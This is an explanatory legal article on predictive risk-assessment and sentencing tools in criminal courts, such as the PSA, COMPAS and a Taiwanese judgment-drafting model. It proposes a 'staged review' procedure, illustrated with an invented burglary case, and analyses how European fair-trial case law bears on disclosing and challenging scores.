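# Staged Review of Predictive Tools in Criminal Courts: How Parties Can Challenge Inputs and Outputs Before a Judge Decides

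## What predictive tools do in criminal courts

A predictive tool in a criminal court is software or a scoring form that turns facts about a case into a forecast or recommendation. Judges in many parts of the United States see such a forecast when they decide whether to release someone before trial, and some see one at sentencing. Parole authorities use similar tools when considering early release. A tool's inputs are the facts, answers and documents entered for one defendant, and its output is the resulting score, risk band or recommended sentence.

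Most of these tools are risk assessments, which estimate how likely a person is to miss a court date or to face a new arrest. Most of the debate concerns two American tools. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product of Northpointe, now Equivant. According to *When it is (also) algorithms and AI that decide on criminal matters* (Lasagni and Contissa, 2020), it draws partly on a form of 137 questions about a person's history and personality. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) requires no interview and uses nine factors from criminal and court records. Its owner, the foundation now called Arnold Ventures, publishes the factors and their weights.

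Sentence recommenders, which use past cases to propose a punishment, are rarer. A magistrates' court in the Malaysian state of Sabah first used one in February 2020, in drug cases, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice*. Taiwan's judicial administration developed a program that drafts the whole judgment. The Taipei Times (2023) reported that its developers had trained a language model on rulings from 1996 to 2021 to draft judgments in drunk-driving and fraud-assistance cases. The draft includes the sentence, and the judge decides whether to adopt it, according to the law firm Winkler Partners' *Taiwan Courts to Introduce AI-Assisted Judgment Drafting*.

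### From a record or an interview to a report

The PSA is the easier one to follow, because anyone can do the sum. Suppose the police arrest a 22-year-old for shoplifting. Records show an earlier charge still pending, one misdemeanour conviction, and one hearing missed last year, for which the court issued a warrant. Using the points in the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), the raw score for a new arrest before trial comes out like this:

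| Fact in the record | Points available | This defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 2 if 22 or younger | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 3 | 3 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Prior violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 0 |
| Missed pretrial hearings, past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more | 1 |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | 2 | 0 |
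| Total | 13 at most | 7 |

The PSA uses a separate point total to predict failure to appear in court. The same defendant has 4 points out of 7 here, two of them for the single missed hearing. A hearing missed while the person was in jail or prison would not count. However, the *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which guides courts in using the PSA, bars staff from scoring anything the person reports about themselves. If the defendant says they were in hospital that day, the missed hearing still counts, though staff can pass the explanation to the judge.

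Published tables then convert the two totals to scales from 1 to 6, as Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* sets out. A third sum, for a new violent arrest, is converted to a flag that is either present or absent. The report should make it clearer what these numbers mean. A fact sheet from Stanford Law School (2019) gives the rates in the data the developers used to build the tool. A new arrest or offence was on record for 10% of people who scored 1 on the new-arrest scale, 30% of those who scored 4 and 55% of those who scored 6. On the violence scale, the rate was only 11.1% even at the top score. The data cover about 750,000 released defendants from 2001 to 2011, in nearly 300 jurisdictions. Each county has to check whether these rates hold for its own defendants today.

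The last step is the report to the judge. In *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research requires each report to show the result for every factor and to keep the three scores separate. It also forbids staff to calculate scores by hand, to avoid mistakes, so a program calculates them. A defence lawyer with the report and the points table can still redo the calculation on paper.

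COMPAS involves more steps, and some of them are not visible. In Michigan, a corrections agent interviews the convicted person for the presentence report, which gives the judge background before sentencing. The agent completes COMPAS at the same time, using the person's answers and official records. The Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017) cautions that many of the questions do not affect the risk score. They are used instead for "needs" scales, which cover matters such as housing or drug use and help in planning supervision.

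For the risk of violence, Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) prints a formula with five components:

risk = − (w × age) − (w × age at first arrest) + (w × history of violence) + (w × vocational and educational problems) + (w × history of noncompliance)

Each component has its own weight, w, and the guide does not give the values of these weights. The program compares the resulting raw score with those of a norm group, a reference sample of other offenders, and converts it to a decile from 1 to 10. Typically, 1 to 4 counts as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

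Northpointe's own example shows how much a person's current age and age at first arrest can affect the risk score. A man of 51 has five past arrests for assault, domestic violence and similar offences, the first at 33. His violence risk falls in decile 3. With the same history of violence, he would be in decile 8 if he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16.

A decile ranks a person against a norm group. Someone in decile 8 scored higher than roughly 70% of that group, which does not mean they have a 70% or 80% chance of reoffending. Northpointe itself notes that if the norm group consists mostly of low-risk people, a person can rank high in it and still be unlikely to commit a violent offence. A judge who reads only the word "high" cannot tell whether this is the case.

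The information that reaches the judge also varies. Under the Michigan manual, agents print a grid of needs with suggested conditions of supervision, and the department states that the results should not drive the decision to recommend prison or a community sentence. In the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, the sentencing judge considered the risk scores themselves.

### The forecast and the decision

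Estimating how likely a new arrest is and deciding what a court should do about it are separate tasks. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk tools, expresses the difference in symbols. The tool's forecast is f(X), where X is the recorded facts. The judge's forecast is g(X, U, ε), where U is information missing from the database, such as signs of remorse, and ε is noise, such as the effect of fatigue or the defendant's demeanour. The judge then makes a decision, D. At sentencing, that decision must also account for retribution and deterrence, which neither forecast measures.

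A score therefore does not determine what a court should decide. Given the 30% rate at score 4, one court might impose strict conditions and another might release the person with a reminder about the next hearing, and more data would not settle who was right. For this reason, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice of a threshold as normative. Whoever drew the bands labeled "low" and "high" has already made such a choice.

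The PSA's designers partly separate the two. Before using the tool, local officials must write a Release Conditions Matrix, a policy that matches scores to conditions such as check-ins. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research advises that the matrix should never include detention or money bail. The separation is easy to miss in practice because the *PSA Scoring App* calculates the scores, incorporates the local matrix and prepares the report in one step. A defendant who objects to the result needs to know which part they are challenging. A wrongly counted hearing is an error of fact, the points assigned to it are a matter of statistics, and the condition attached to the score is county policy, which a defendant can challenge without disputing the forecast.

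The line between prediction and decision is harder to draw for sentence recommenders, because their output already has the form of a decision. Researchers can check a risk score against later events, at least for people whom the court released, although they usually count arrests or convictions, and many crimes lead to neither. But no later event can show that eighteen months was the correct sentence. A recommender built on past cases can match what earlier judges did, which helps consistency, but that doesn't show whether those judges were right.

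### What an outsider can inspect

Most of these tools are simple, though public discussion tends to call them all "AI". Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk assessments in use rest on older actuarial statistics. The PSA's developers used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of a yes-or-no event from several facts at once, and rounded the results into points. With a points-based formula like this, an outsider can inspect the facts, weights and arithmetic that determine an individual's score. COMPAS appears to have a similar additive structure, judging by researchers' attempts to reconstruct it. A defence expert could follow the mathematics, but the company keeps the weights secret.

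In a machine-learned model, a learning program works out the form of the rule from past cases, rather than developers fixing it in advance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one such tool in use for criminal risk assessment, at Pennsylvania's parole board. It is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. Lasagni and Contissa point out that the source code of a machine-learned system shows how the learning program operates, but not the model it produced. An outsider with access can still examine the inputs and training data, count the errors, and change one input at a time to see how the output changes. Outsiders can also inspect design choices. For example, partial disclosure about HART, a risk tool that police in Durham, England, developed with the University of Cambridge, revealed that its designers preferred wrongly rating a low-risk person as high-risk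 to the opposite mistake.

Language models, such as the one behind the Taiwanese drafts, generate text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Their output is the easiest to read, and a lawyer can check a draft's facts against the file and the statute. But the reasons in the draft are also generated text, and they may not reflect what in the training data or the input produced the proposed sentence. A fluent explanation may therefore be less useful to the defendant than the PSA's plain list of points.

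### Where courts use them, and who acts on the output

Predictive tools are most common at bail. Four American states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) have adopted the PSA statewide. *Implementing the PSA*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, lists more than 140 counties and cities elsewhere that use it, three of which joined in 2026. Other places use rival tools or build their own, so total use is wider. There is no equally clear count for sentencing and parole, though Michigan has used versions of COMPAS at both stages.

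There is less evidence about Europe. The Council of Europe describes the use of predictive tools by judges in criminal trials as "very rare in Europe", but it relies on an ethical charter from 2018. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review found that research was overwhelmingly concentrated in the United States, which is consistent with rare use in Europe but measures where studies are focused, not how often courts use the tools. European judges certainly used these tools much less than American judges in 2018, and probably still do. European police, however, have used individual risk scores, including HART.

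In all the court systems described so far, a human is in the loop, at least on paper, which means a person must act before the output has any effect. In Malaysia, for instance, a judge told GovInsider that the recommendation does not bind the court (*How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing*). A human is on the loop if the output takes effect unless a supervisor steps in, as would happen if a jail released everyone with a low score by default and an officer could object. A human is out of the loop if the output takes effect and nobody has the task of stopping it.

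Having a judge in the loop is a weak guarantee, since a judge who signs a draft without reading it still counts as being in the loop. Staged review would require more. The parties would first learn what went into the tool and challenge any input they think is wrong, and they and the judge would make their own analysis of the facts and the law. They would then compare the tool's output with that analysis, and either side could contest the output. The judge would decide the case and give reasons only after these steps. No known law enacts the whole procedure, which is pieced together from scholarly proposals, court rulings and partial practice.

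## The procedure step by step, on one invented case

This case and the tool in it are invented. A court has convicted a 23-year-old man of burgling a shop at night, and a judge must choose between prison and supervision in the community. The probation service uses a points-based form to estimate how likely he is to be convicted again within two years.

| Fact | Points available | This defendant |
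|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 2 | 2 |
| On bail at the time of the offence | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more | 1 |
| Breaches of a court order | 1 for one, 2 for two or more | 1 |
| Total | 7 at most | 5 |

A score of 0 to 2 counts as low risk, 3 or 4 as medium and 5 to 7 as high. The published reconviction rate within two years is 15% in the low band, 30% in the medium band and 50% in the high band. With 5 points, the defendant is in the high band.

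In many courts the judge would read that result straight away. American bail judges, for example, receive the PSA's scores before or during the hearing, according to *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), a study of how judges respond to the tool. In staged review, most of the work happens before the judge sees the result. The review has six stages, each with a rule for what happens if something goes wrong. Most of these rules are invented for this example, because the published proposals rarely address such failures.

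| Stage | Who acts | What they file | If the stage fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice and disclosure | Probation service | Inputs and their sources, scoring rules, validation data, sealed output | The output stays sealed |
| 2. Challenge to inputs | Both parties, then the judge | Confirmation or objection for each input, a ruling, a new sealed output | A fact that nobody can prove earns no points |
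| 3. Own analysis | Both parties, then the judge | Arguments that mention no score, then the judge's provisional view | Without a provisional view, the output stays sealed |
| 4. Release and comparison | Clerk, then the judge and parties | The output with its breakdown, a note of agreements and differences | Without a breakdown, the judge sets the output aside |
| 5. Challenge to the output | Either party, then the judge | Objection, reply, ruling | The judge corrects, limits or excludes a faulty output |
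| 6. Reasoned decision | Judge | Written reasons, including the weight given to the output | The defendant can appeal on that ground |

### Checking the facts while the score is sealed

The probation service first tells both sides that it intends to use the tool. It files the list of inputs, the document behind each one, the scoring rules, and the results of any validation, which is a check of the tool's forecasts against what later happened to people in the population the court uses it on. The score goes to the court clerk in a sealed file. If the disclosure is incomplete, the clerk keeps the file sealed. If the service never completes the disclosure, the judge sentences without the tool.

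The service also has to keep an exact copy of what it ran. Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Due Process, and Criminal Sentencing*, call for a preserved "snapshot" of the algorithm and its input data whenever AI produces a risk assessment. For a paper form, the snapshot is a dated points table. The snapshot matters more for a tool that keeps learning from new data. Without it, if the tool gave the same man a different score a month later, nobody could tell whether the cause was a correction to his record or a change in the software. Villasenor and Foggo would also stop companies from using trade secrecy to block access. A court could let the defence examine the tool under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it.

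Sealing works imperfectly with a tool this simple, because anyone with the points table can add up the score in a few seconds. It does little harm if the lawyers do this, since the aim is to keep the number from the judge. The scoring rules therefore go only to the parties at this stage and reach the judge later, with the output. A judge who has sentenced hundreds of people with the same form may still know the points by heart, and no filing rule can prevent that.

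In stage 2, each side confirms or disputes each input in writing. The list has the defendant on bail in another case when he broke into the shop, and gives the court database as the source. His lawyer files an order showing that the other case, and the bail with it, had ended eight days before the burglary. Nobody had updated the database. The judge rules that the defendant was not on bail, and the probation service runs the same version of the tool again. The new score of 4 replaces the 5 in the sealed file.

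Correcting that one clerical error lowers the defendant's stated risk by 20 percentage points, from the 50% band to the 30% band. Much of the drop occurs because the tool reports risk in bands. If the same correction had taken someone from 4 to 3, the stated risk would not have changed.

The service has to prove any input that a party disputes. An undisputed input stands, though the judge can reopen it if a document turns up later.

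Parts of this check already exist. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned that the defendant could verify the answers he had given for his COMPAS assessment, as *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts. That falls short of having a judge rule on the answers before the score arrives. The American Arbitration Association comes closer with a private arbitration service for construction disputes, described in its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. An AI system summarises each side's case, and the parties confirm that the summary is accurate before the system analyses the evidence.

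### The analyses, then the score

Both sides now write their own analysis of the facts and the law, without mentioning a score. The prosecutor asks for nine months in prison, because the defendant broke in at night and has a previous conviction for theft. The defence asks for supervision in the community, noting that he has started an apprenticeship since his arrest and arguing that his youth makes him less to blame. The tool adds 2 points of risk for his youth, but this doesn't contradict the defence's argument, which is about blame rather than prediction.

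The judge then records a provisional view, a short, dated assessment of the case written before seeing the tool's output. The judge thinks the burglary does not call for prison and eighteen months of supervision would be enough. Because of the theft conviction, the judge estimates the chance of another conviction within two years at about one in three, and would therefore add a night curfew.

If a party files nothing, the judge relies on that party's arguments at the hearing. The clerk does not release the tool's output until the judge has recorded a view. Schlegel (2025), a Louisiana appeal judge, proposes a similar order of work for generative AI. *AI in Chambers* sets out ten phases and allows no generative AI in the first, when the judge reviews the briefs and the record. Schlegel's *The Order of Work* adds a technical lock that keeps the drafting tools unavailable until the judge has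 set a preliminary direction and explained the reasoning. However, these tools help to express a decision and do not recommend one, so they give no rival answer to compare with the judge's. Experiments can test whether forming a view first keeps a number from swaying the judge.

Once the provisional view is on file, the clerk releases the output to the judge and both parties at the same time. The output shows 4 points, the medium band, a rate of 30% and the points for each fact. The judge and the parties note where their own analyses agree with it, where they differ, and which facts explain each agreement or difference. An output that gave only the word "medium" would be inadequate at this stage because they would have no reasons to compare with their own.

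### What agreement and disagreement show

The judge's estimate of one in three and the tool's 30% are both based partly on the theft conviction, so their agreement is not confirmation from two independent sources.

Suppose the judge thinks a similar man without the conviction would have a 20% chance of reconviction, which is odds of 1 to 4, and that the conviction doubles those odds to 1 to 2, or 33%. If the judge then treats the tool's rating as fresh evidence of the same strength, the judge counts the conviction twice and doubles the odds again to 1 to 1, or 50%.

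The judge and the tool can also agree while relying on the same error. If the theft conviction belonged to another man with the same name, and nobody noticed at stage 2, both would have overestimated the risk and still agreed.

The parties can test the overlap by removing the shared fact, the conviction, and scoring the form again. Without it, the defendant has 3 points and is still in the medium band. The bands are so wide that the tool's result matches the judge's estimate even without the judge's main reason, so the match is poor support for that reason. It would be stronger support if the judge and the tool had relied on different information, for instance if the judge's estimate had come from a psychiatrist's interview and the tool's from the criminal record.

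This kind of overlap is probably common. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) trained a separate machine-learning model on each judge's decisions in misdemeanour bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, and found that small, readable formulas could generally capture them. If judges mostly follow a few recorded facts, and a tool uses similar facts, the two will often agree whether or not they are right. But a formula can reproduce a judge's decisions without reflecting how the judge reasoned, and sentencing a burglar probably leaves more room for individual detail than a misdemeanour bail hearing does.

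Slobogin (2025) argues in *Proving the Future in Criminal Cases* that expert evidence of dangerousness should have "incremental validity", meaning that it should make the decision-maker more accurate than they would have been without it. A score that mostly reflects a conviction the judge has already weighed may add very little.

Disagreement is more useful because it prompts the parties to look for a cause. If nobody had corrected the bail entry, the tool would have returned 50% against the judge's one in three, and a search for the cause might have uncovered the mistake. The estimates could also differ because the judge knows about the apprenticeship, which is not an input, or because the judge's estimate contains the human noise that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. The disagreement may also be about the sentence rather than the forecast, since a judge can accept a 50% risk and still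 think that prison is out of proportion to the offence.

The defendant's later conduct cannot settle who was right in a single case. If the defendant stays out of trouble for two years, that is consistent with either a 30% or a 50% risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat whether humans or machines forecast better as a separate question from what happens when a judge decides with a tool's help. Answering either question takes many cases.

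### Challenging the score and deciding

Either side may now contest the output. The defence uses the validation data from stage 1, which cover 400 people in the medium band whom local courts had sentenced. Of these, 92 (23%) had a new conviction within two years, compared with the published rate of 30%.

Chance could account for some of the difference. The usual approximation for a 95% interval, where p is the observed rate and n the number of people, is:

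p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.23 ± 1.96 × √(0.23 × 0.77/400) ≈ 0.23 ± 0.04

The interval runs from about 19% to 27%, so the published rate lies outside it. If the true rate were 30%, about 120 of the 400 people would have had a new conviction. The tool is therefore poorly calibrated for this band in this area, meaning that the risk it states does not closely match how often the event occurs among people with that rating. The interval describes uncertainty about the group's rate, not about this defendant's own risk, which could be well above or below that range.

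The prosecutor replies that the defendant has 4 points, the top of the medium band, and that people with 4 points probably reoffend more often than people with 3. This is a fair point, but the published 30% is also an average for both scores, so it should be compared with the 23%. The probation service could split the 400 people by score, but each rate would then be based on fewer people and have a wider interval. The judge allows the output to stay in the case, with the local rate replacing the published one.

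Parties can also bring a challenge on other grounds. Slobogin would apply the rules on scientific evidence to expert opinion about dangerousness, requiring it to be relevant to the legal question, accurate enough, helpful to the decision-maker, and presented in a way that does not cause prejudice. Under Villasenor and Foggo's principle of consistency, the defence could object that the tool had given a materially different rating, at another time, to someone with practically the same profile.

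A judge can save time by taking objections in a sensible order. Melissa Hamilton, a legal scholar at the University of Surrey, proposes three checks, which her university summarised in *AI sentencing tools need to be closely scrutinised, says new study* (2020). The judge first asks whether the tool is relevant to the case, then whether it can distinguish people who reoffend from people who do not. The judge examines how trustworthy the tool's results are in practice only if it passes both checks. A tool that predicts missed court dates could fail the relevance check at sentencing, so nobody would need to argue about its statistics.

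If the judge excludes the output, the sentence has to rest on the remaining evidence. The judge has already seen the score and cannot forget it, but the provisional view is on file. If the sentence moved towards the excluded score, an appeal court could check whether anything else explains the change. The choice is harder when a tool has no local validation data, because nobody in court can tell whether its rates hold in that area. A strict version of staged review would exclude the tool's output, and a lenient one would admit it with a warning.

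In stage 6, the judge decides and gives written reasons covering the facts and the law, the ruling on each objection, the weight given to the output, and any change from the provisional view. Here the judge keeps the eighteen months of supervision, which was based on the seriousness of the burglary, but drops the curfew. The curfew was based on a risk of about one in three, and the best local figure is now just under one in four (23%). Another judge could accept that figure and still impose a curfew, but would have to explain why the risk was high enough to justify it.

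It is less clear whether the parties should be able to read the provisional view. Some legal systems keep a judge's deliberations secret. Lemaire's doctoral thesis for the universities of Namur and Liège, *La transformation digitale de la justice*, analyses the tension between that secrecy and the duty to give reasons. One compromise would be to keep the provisional view sealed unless an appeal court asked for it.

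### Who has proposed what

Garrett and Monahan observe in *Judging Risk* that criminal justice lacks the detailed regulations on risk assessment that other areas of law have. They found that judges' use of risk assessment at sentencing varied widely even in Virginia, whose tool was regarded as a national model.

The closest example to a complete procedure is a proposal for civil cases. In *The agentic referee*, Schwartz (2026) suggests that an AI system could propose a ruling in a discovery dispute, where the parties disagree over what information one side must give the other. Both sides would see exactly what the system produced and could object to any part of it. A judge would then decide the contested points independently. Schwartz, a California judge, wants to shorten the wait for hearings. In the department where she presided until recently, the first available date for a motion was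 more than four months away.

Schwartz's proposal includes disclosure, challenge and an independent decision, but the machine drafts a ruling first. This saves time because the judge forms no view on uncontested points and already has a proposed ruling when considering the contested ones. Schwartz notes that much of the benefit would disappear if the judge had to verify the whole draft before the parties saw it. Staged review requires the judge to analyse the entire case first, so it may not save time, and it would be hard to fit into short hearings.

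Schwartz's proposal also requires both parties to consent and have lawyers, and they should have roughly comparable capacity to examine the draft. These conditions would exclude many criminal cases, since many defendants have far fewer resources than the prosecution.

The American Arbitration Association's service is already in use, but it does not let the parties challenge the output. They check the summary of their case but never see the award that the AI system drafts for the human arbitrator. They can comment on some of the other AI-generated material, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator*. The arbitrator reviews the draft award and can revise it, but the parties cannot point out mistakes in its reasoning before the award is issued.

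Lemaire's proposal is the closest academic match for the later stages. She would bring what she calls the algorithmic element into the adversarial debate, where each side can know and comment on the material before the court. The judge would take an active part and give fuller reasons. This covers much of stages 4 to 6, though Lemaire developed it for Belgian procedural law, not specifically for criminal sentencing. She also considers the risk that parties will use the debate to delay the case. Staged review carries the same risk, since a party could dispute every input to gain time, so a court would need to set deadlines.

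### Differences from later review, expert evidence and certification

The most common alternative is for a person to review the result afterwards. European Union law prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect, unless a law authorises them and provides safeguards, which must include a right to human intervention. In the invented case, such a review might well have found the bail error. But by then the defendant could already have been in prison, and the reviewer would have started from an existing sentence.

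Lasagni and Contissa doubt that later review is an effective remedy, even when it is prompt. They argue that reviewers who cannot examine how a system reached its result can do little more than choose whether to trust it. Staged review gives the judge a corrected list of facts and an independent analysis, which help most when the tool is simple. If the model is opaque, the judge may still be unable to explain why its result differs from the provisional view.

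*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 responses to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics. The responses disagreed on what it means for a decision to be contestable, but generally treated it as needing the same processes as for human decisions. The paper also discusses Marco Almada's argument that people should not have to wait for an appeal and that designers should build systems to allow challenges from the start. Staged review lies between these positions because it uses familiar court procedures, such as written objections and rulings, but moves them ahead of the decision.

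Expert evidence is a closer comparison, because a court can test it before relying on it. In American federal courts, judges admit expert testimony only if it more likely than not meets the rule for experts. But if nobody objects, the judge need not make findings on whether it does, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025). In staged review, disclosure and the provisional view happen whether or not anyone objects. Another difference is that a lawyer can question an expert about an assumption but can only have a score recalculated. The rules on expert evidence also don't automatically apply at sentencing, where Villasenor and Foggo note that the protections governing evidence at trial are often missing.

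Slobogin wants courts to extend the rules on scientific evidence to predictions of dangerousness. Lasagni and Contissa argue that courts cannot treat an AI assessment as ordinary expert evidence, because judges lack the skills to understand and review it. The strength of this objection depends on the tool. A judge can check the bail order, add up four numbers and see that 92 out of 400 is 23%. Very few judges could check a random forest in a comparable way, so the objection is serious for that kind of tool.

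Lasagni and Contissa would therefore have a public authority take part in certifying tools before any court uses them. Their model is the EU's system for medical devices, which sets stricter checks for riskier products. Certification would cover the software and the people and rules around it, and regular audits would follow. They think this could be enough where the stakes are relatively low, such as for offences that carry only a fine. In more serious cases they would add safeguards, including the right to have a second tool repeat the assessment on appeal.

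Certification and staged review catch different mistakes. A certifying body with local data could have found that the medium band's real rate was 23% and corrected the error for every defendant at once. But it could not have known that one man's bail had ended eight days before a burglary. A defence lawyer with one client and a few days to prepare, meanwhile, cannot audit a tool's training data.

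Metikoš, in *Explaining and Contesting Judicial Profiling Systems*, argues that litigants need an explanation of how a system reached its output about them, and that developers and courts must plan for this while the system is being built. The invented form meets that requirement because its breakdown is the explanation. If a developer has built a model that cannot provide an explanation, a disclosure order at stage 1 comes too late to help.

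## What the right to a fair trial requires

In Europe, the right to a fair trial rests mainly on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among the member states of the Council of Europe. People who think a state has breached the treaty can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In 2020, Lasagni and Contissa found no European case law on predictive tools in criminal courts. *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper by the Court's registry, gathers older rulings on electronic evidence, biased tests and the duty to give reasons. The registry says it does not mean to anticipate how the Court will decide cases about AI.

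Any claim that Article 6 supports staged review is therefore an argument from neighbouring cases. The main argument has three premises:

1. Each party must be able to comment on material that may influence the court's decision.
2. A predictive tool's output may influence that decision.
3. Nobody can comment usefully on an output without knowing what produced it.

If all three are true, the parties must be able to comment on the output and on the inputs and rules behind it.

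### Which right applies at which stage

| Decision or complaint | Article | What the person can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Detention before trial | 5(3) and 5(4) | To appear promptly before a judge, and to have a court rule on whether the detention is lawful |
| Verdict and sentence | 6(1) and 6(3) | A fair hearing before an independent and impartial court, with time and facilities to prepare a defence |
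| Guilt | 6(2) | The presumption of innocence until the prosecution proves guilt |
| Breach of any of these rights | 13 | An effective remedy |

Article 6 covers the sentence as well as the verdict. In *Paraskeva Todorova v. Bulgaria* (2010), a court refused to suspend a Roma woman's prison sentence, reasoning that her minority did not regard a suspended sentence as a conviction. The Strasbourg Court found that this was discrimination and breached Article 14, read together with Article 6.

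The main guarantees for detention before trial are in Article 5, on liberty, because a judge who orders it has not yet decided the charge. According to the Council of Europe's *Relevant human rights and principles*, problems that arise under Article 6 also arise under the judicial guarantees in Article 5(3) and 5(4). The reasoning in a detention order helps to determine whether the detention is arbitrary, although a flaw in the order does not automatically make the detention unlawful. Courts use predictive tools most at bail, so these guarantees are important, but they leave open how much of a full Article 6 hearing a defendant can demand when a judge has to decide quickly.

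### The right to comment

The case law clearly supports the parties' right to comment on material meant to influence the court. The accused must be able to study such material and dispute its existence, contents and authenticity, in a suitable form and in good time. The Council of Europe adds that withholding evidence that could reduce a sentence violates Article 6, and that courts may not set aside the right to comment to save time.

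The right also applies whether or not the material changed the result, a point Peluso Lopes (2025) takes from *Nideröst-Huber v. Switzerland* (1997) in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*. If a defendant never had the chance to dispute a score, a judge therefore does not answer the objection by saying "I would have passed the same sentence without the score." This helps defendants a great deal because, as Peluso Lopes points out, nobody can work out how much a score influenced a judge.

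The right to comment does not include a right to see everything. In *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v. Iceland* (2019), prosecutors had collected a vast amount of data from a collapsed bank and searched it with special software. The bankers on trial complained that they had no say in the search and no access to the full collection. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that prosecutors could sift such a mass of data, but said that letting the defence help set the criteria was an important safeguard. It also found that refusing to let the defence run further searches of documents the prosecution had already tagged raised an issue in principle. The Court found no violation, however, because the prosecutors did not know what was in the full collection either and the defendants had never formally asked a court for access. A defence lawyer who wants a tool's validation data should therefore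 make a formal request and keep a record of it.

The Icelandic case also shows that a trial can satisfy equality of arms without satisfying the right to an adversarial hearing, although the two usually go together. Equality of arms means that each side can present its case without being at a substantial disadvantage to the other. If a company hides a tool's weights from both the prosecutor and the defendant, a court might find no inequality between them. But neither can comment properly on the score, so the defendant's better argument is the right to an adversarial hearing.

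### Whether a score is more than a research aid

Judges read textbooks and search for precedents in private, and nobody expects them to tell the parties what they read. If a predictive tool is just another research aid, its output is not evidence and the parties have no right to comment on it.

The right to comment extends to submissions by an independent member of the national legal service, as Peluso Lopes notes, even though such an official takes neither side. A probation service that files a risk score has no better claim to be exempt from comment, so the tool's supposed neutrality doesn't make it a research aid.

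A textbook also differs from a score because it covers the law in general, which both sides can argue about without knowing which book the judge opened. A score is a claim about one person, who may be the only one able to show that it is wrong, as with the outdated bail entry in the invented burglary case.

The objection is stronger when the judge runs the tool. The Council of Europe describes the right as covering evidence adduced, or observations filed, with a view to influencing the court. A score from the probation service fits that description. But if a judge types the facts of a case into a language model in chambers, no one has filed anything. Peluso Lopes also gives a broader wording, under which the parties must be able to study "the evidence before the court", regardless of who put it there.

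A sensible line is between general questions and questions about the defendant. A judge who asks for recent burglary precedents is doing research, but one who asks what sentence a particular burglar should get receives a recommendation that the defendant should be able to see. This line is an inference from the case law, not a ruling. The premise that an output may influence the decision, in the sense relevant to Article 6, is therefore strong for scores that someone files with the court and only arguable for tools that judges consult alone.

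### From the output to what produced it

A defendant who is shown only the word "high" can say that he disagrees, but little else. The case that best supports a right to examine the basis for a result is *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023). Turkish courts had convicted a man of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation, and the decisive evidence was data indicating that he had used an encrypted messaging app called ByLock. The intelligence services kept the raw data from him, and the courts refused to have an independent expert examine it. The services' own lists of users were also inconsistent with each other. The Strasbourg Court found a violation of Article 6.

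*Yalçınkaya* resembles disputes over predictive tools in that the defendant knew the conclusion, that he had used the ByLock app, but could not test the data that led to it. However, that data determined whether he was guilty, whereas a risk score is usually one of several things a judge considers at sentencing. A court could therefore accept *Yalçınkaya* and still require less disclosure for a score. The Council of Europe says only that the right to an adversarial hearing is "likely" to require an opportunity to challenge an AI system's scientific validity, biases and possible errors.

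The premise that a fair trial requires disclosure is strongest for inputs. Each input is a statement about the defendant, disclosing it takes little effort, and a single mistake can move the defendant into another risk band. The premise is less certain for weights and source code, where the defendant's interest in disclosure conflicts with a company's interest in protecting its trade secrets.

### Presumptions, reasons and remedies

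A score can work like a presumption, because the court treats the person as high-risk unless somebody shows otherwise. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Salabiaku v. France* (1988) that criminal law may use presumptions of fact or law, but only within "reasonable limits", which must leave the defendant a real chance to overcome them. Lasagni and Contissa argue that an opaque score could fail this test. Their example is HART, the Durham police tool that errs towards high ratings. A defendant who can't find out what caused the rating can't rebut the presumption in practice.

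Staged review would ease this problem by requiring the probation service to prove any input the defendant disputes. This works when the input is false, but a true input is harder to rebut. The burglar is 23, so he can avoid the two points for his age only by attacking the statistics behind them. It is also unclear how far Article 6(2) helps him, because the presumption of innocence, as worded there, lasts only until the prosecution has proved guilt. It therefore fits a bail hearing better than a sentencing hearing.

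Lasagni and Contissa note that it is uncertain whether a person may refuse to fill in a questionnaire like the one for COMPAS. The answers can lead to a heavier penalty, so the right to remain silent is relevant.

The duty to give reasons requires courts to state the grounds of a decision clearly enough for the accused to use a right of appeal (*Hadjianastassiou v. Greece*, 1992). A court need not answer every argument in detail, but it must reply specifically to those that are decisive (*Moreira Ferreira v. Portugal (no. 2)*, 2017). The European Court of Human Rights also considers whether the reasons are automatic or stereotyped. In the burglary case, the judge would have to answer the defence's point about the local reconviction rate if the decision on a curfew depended on it, and a standard statement that the court "took the risk assessment into account" would not be enough.

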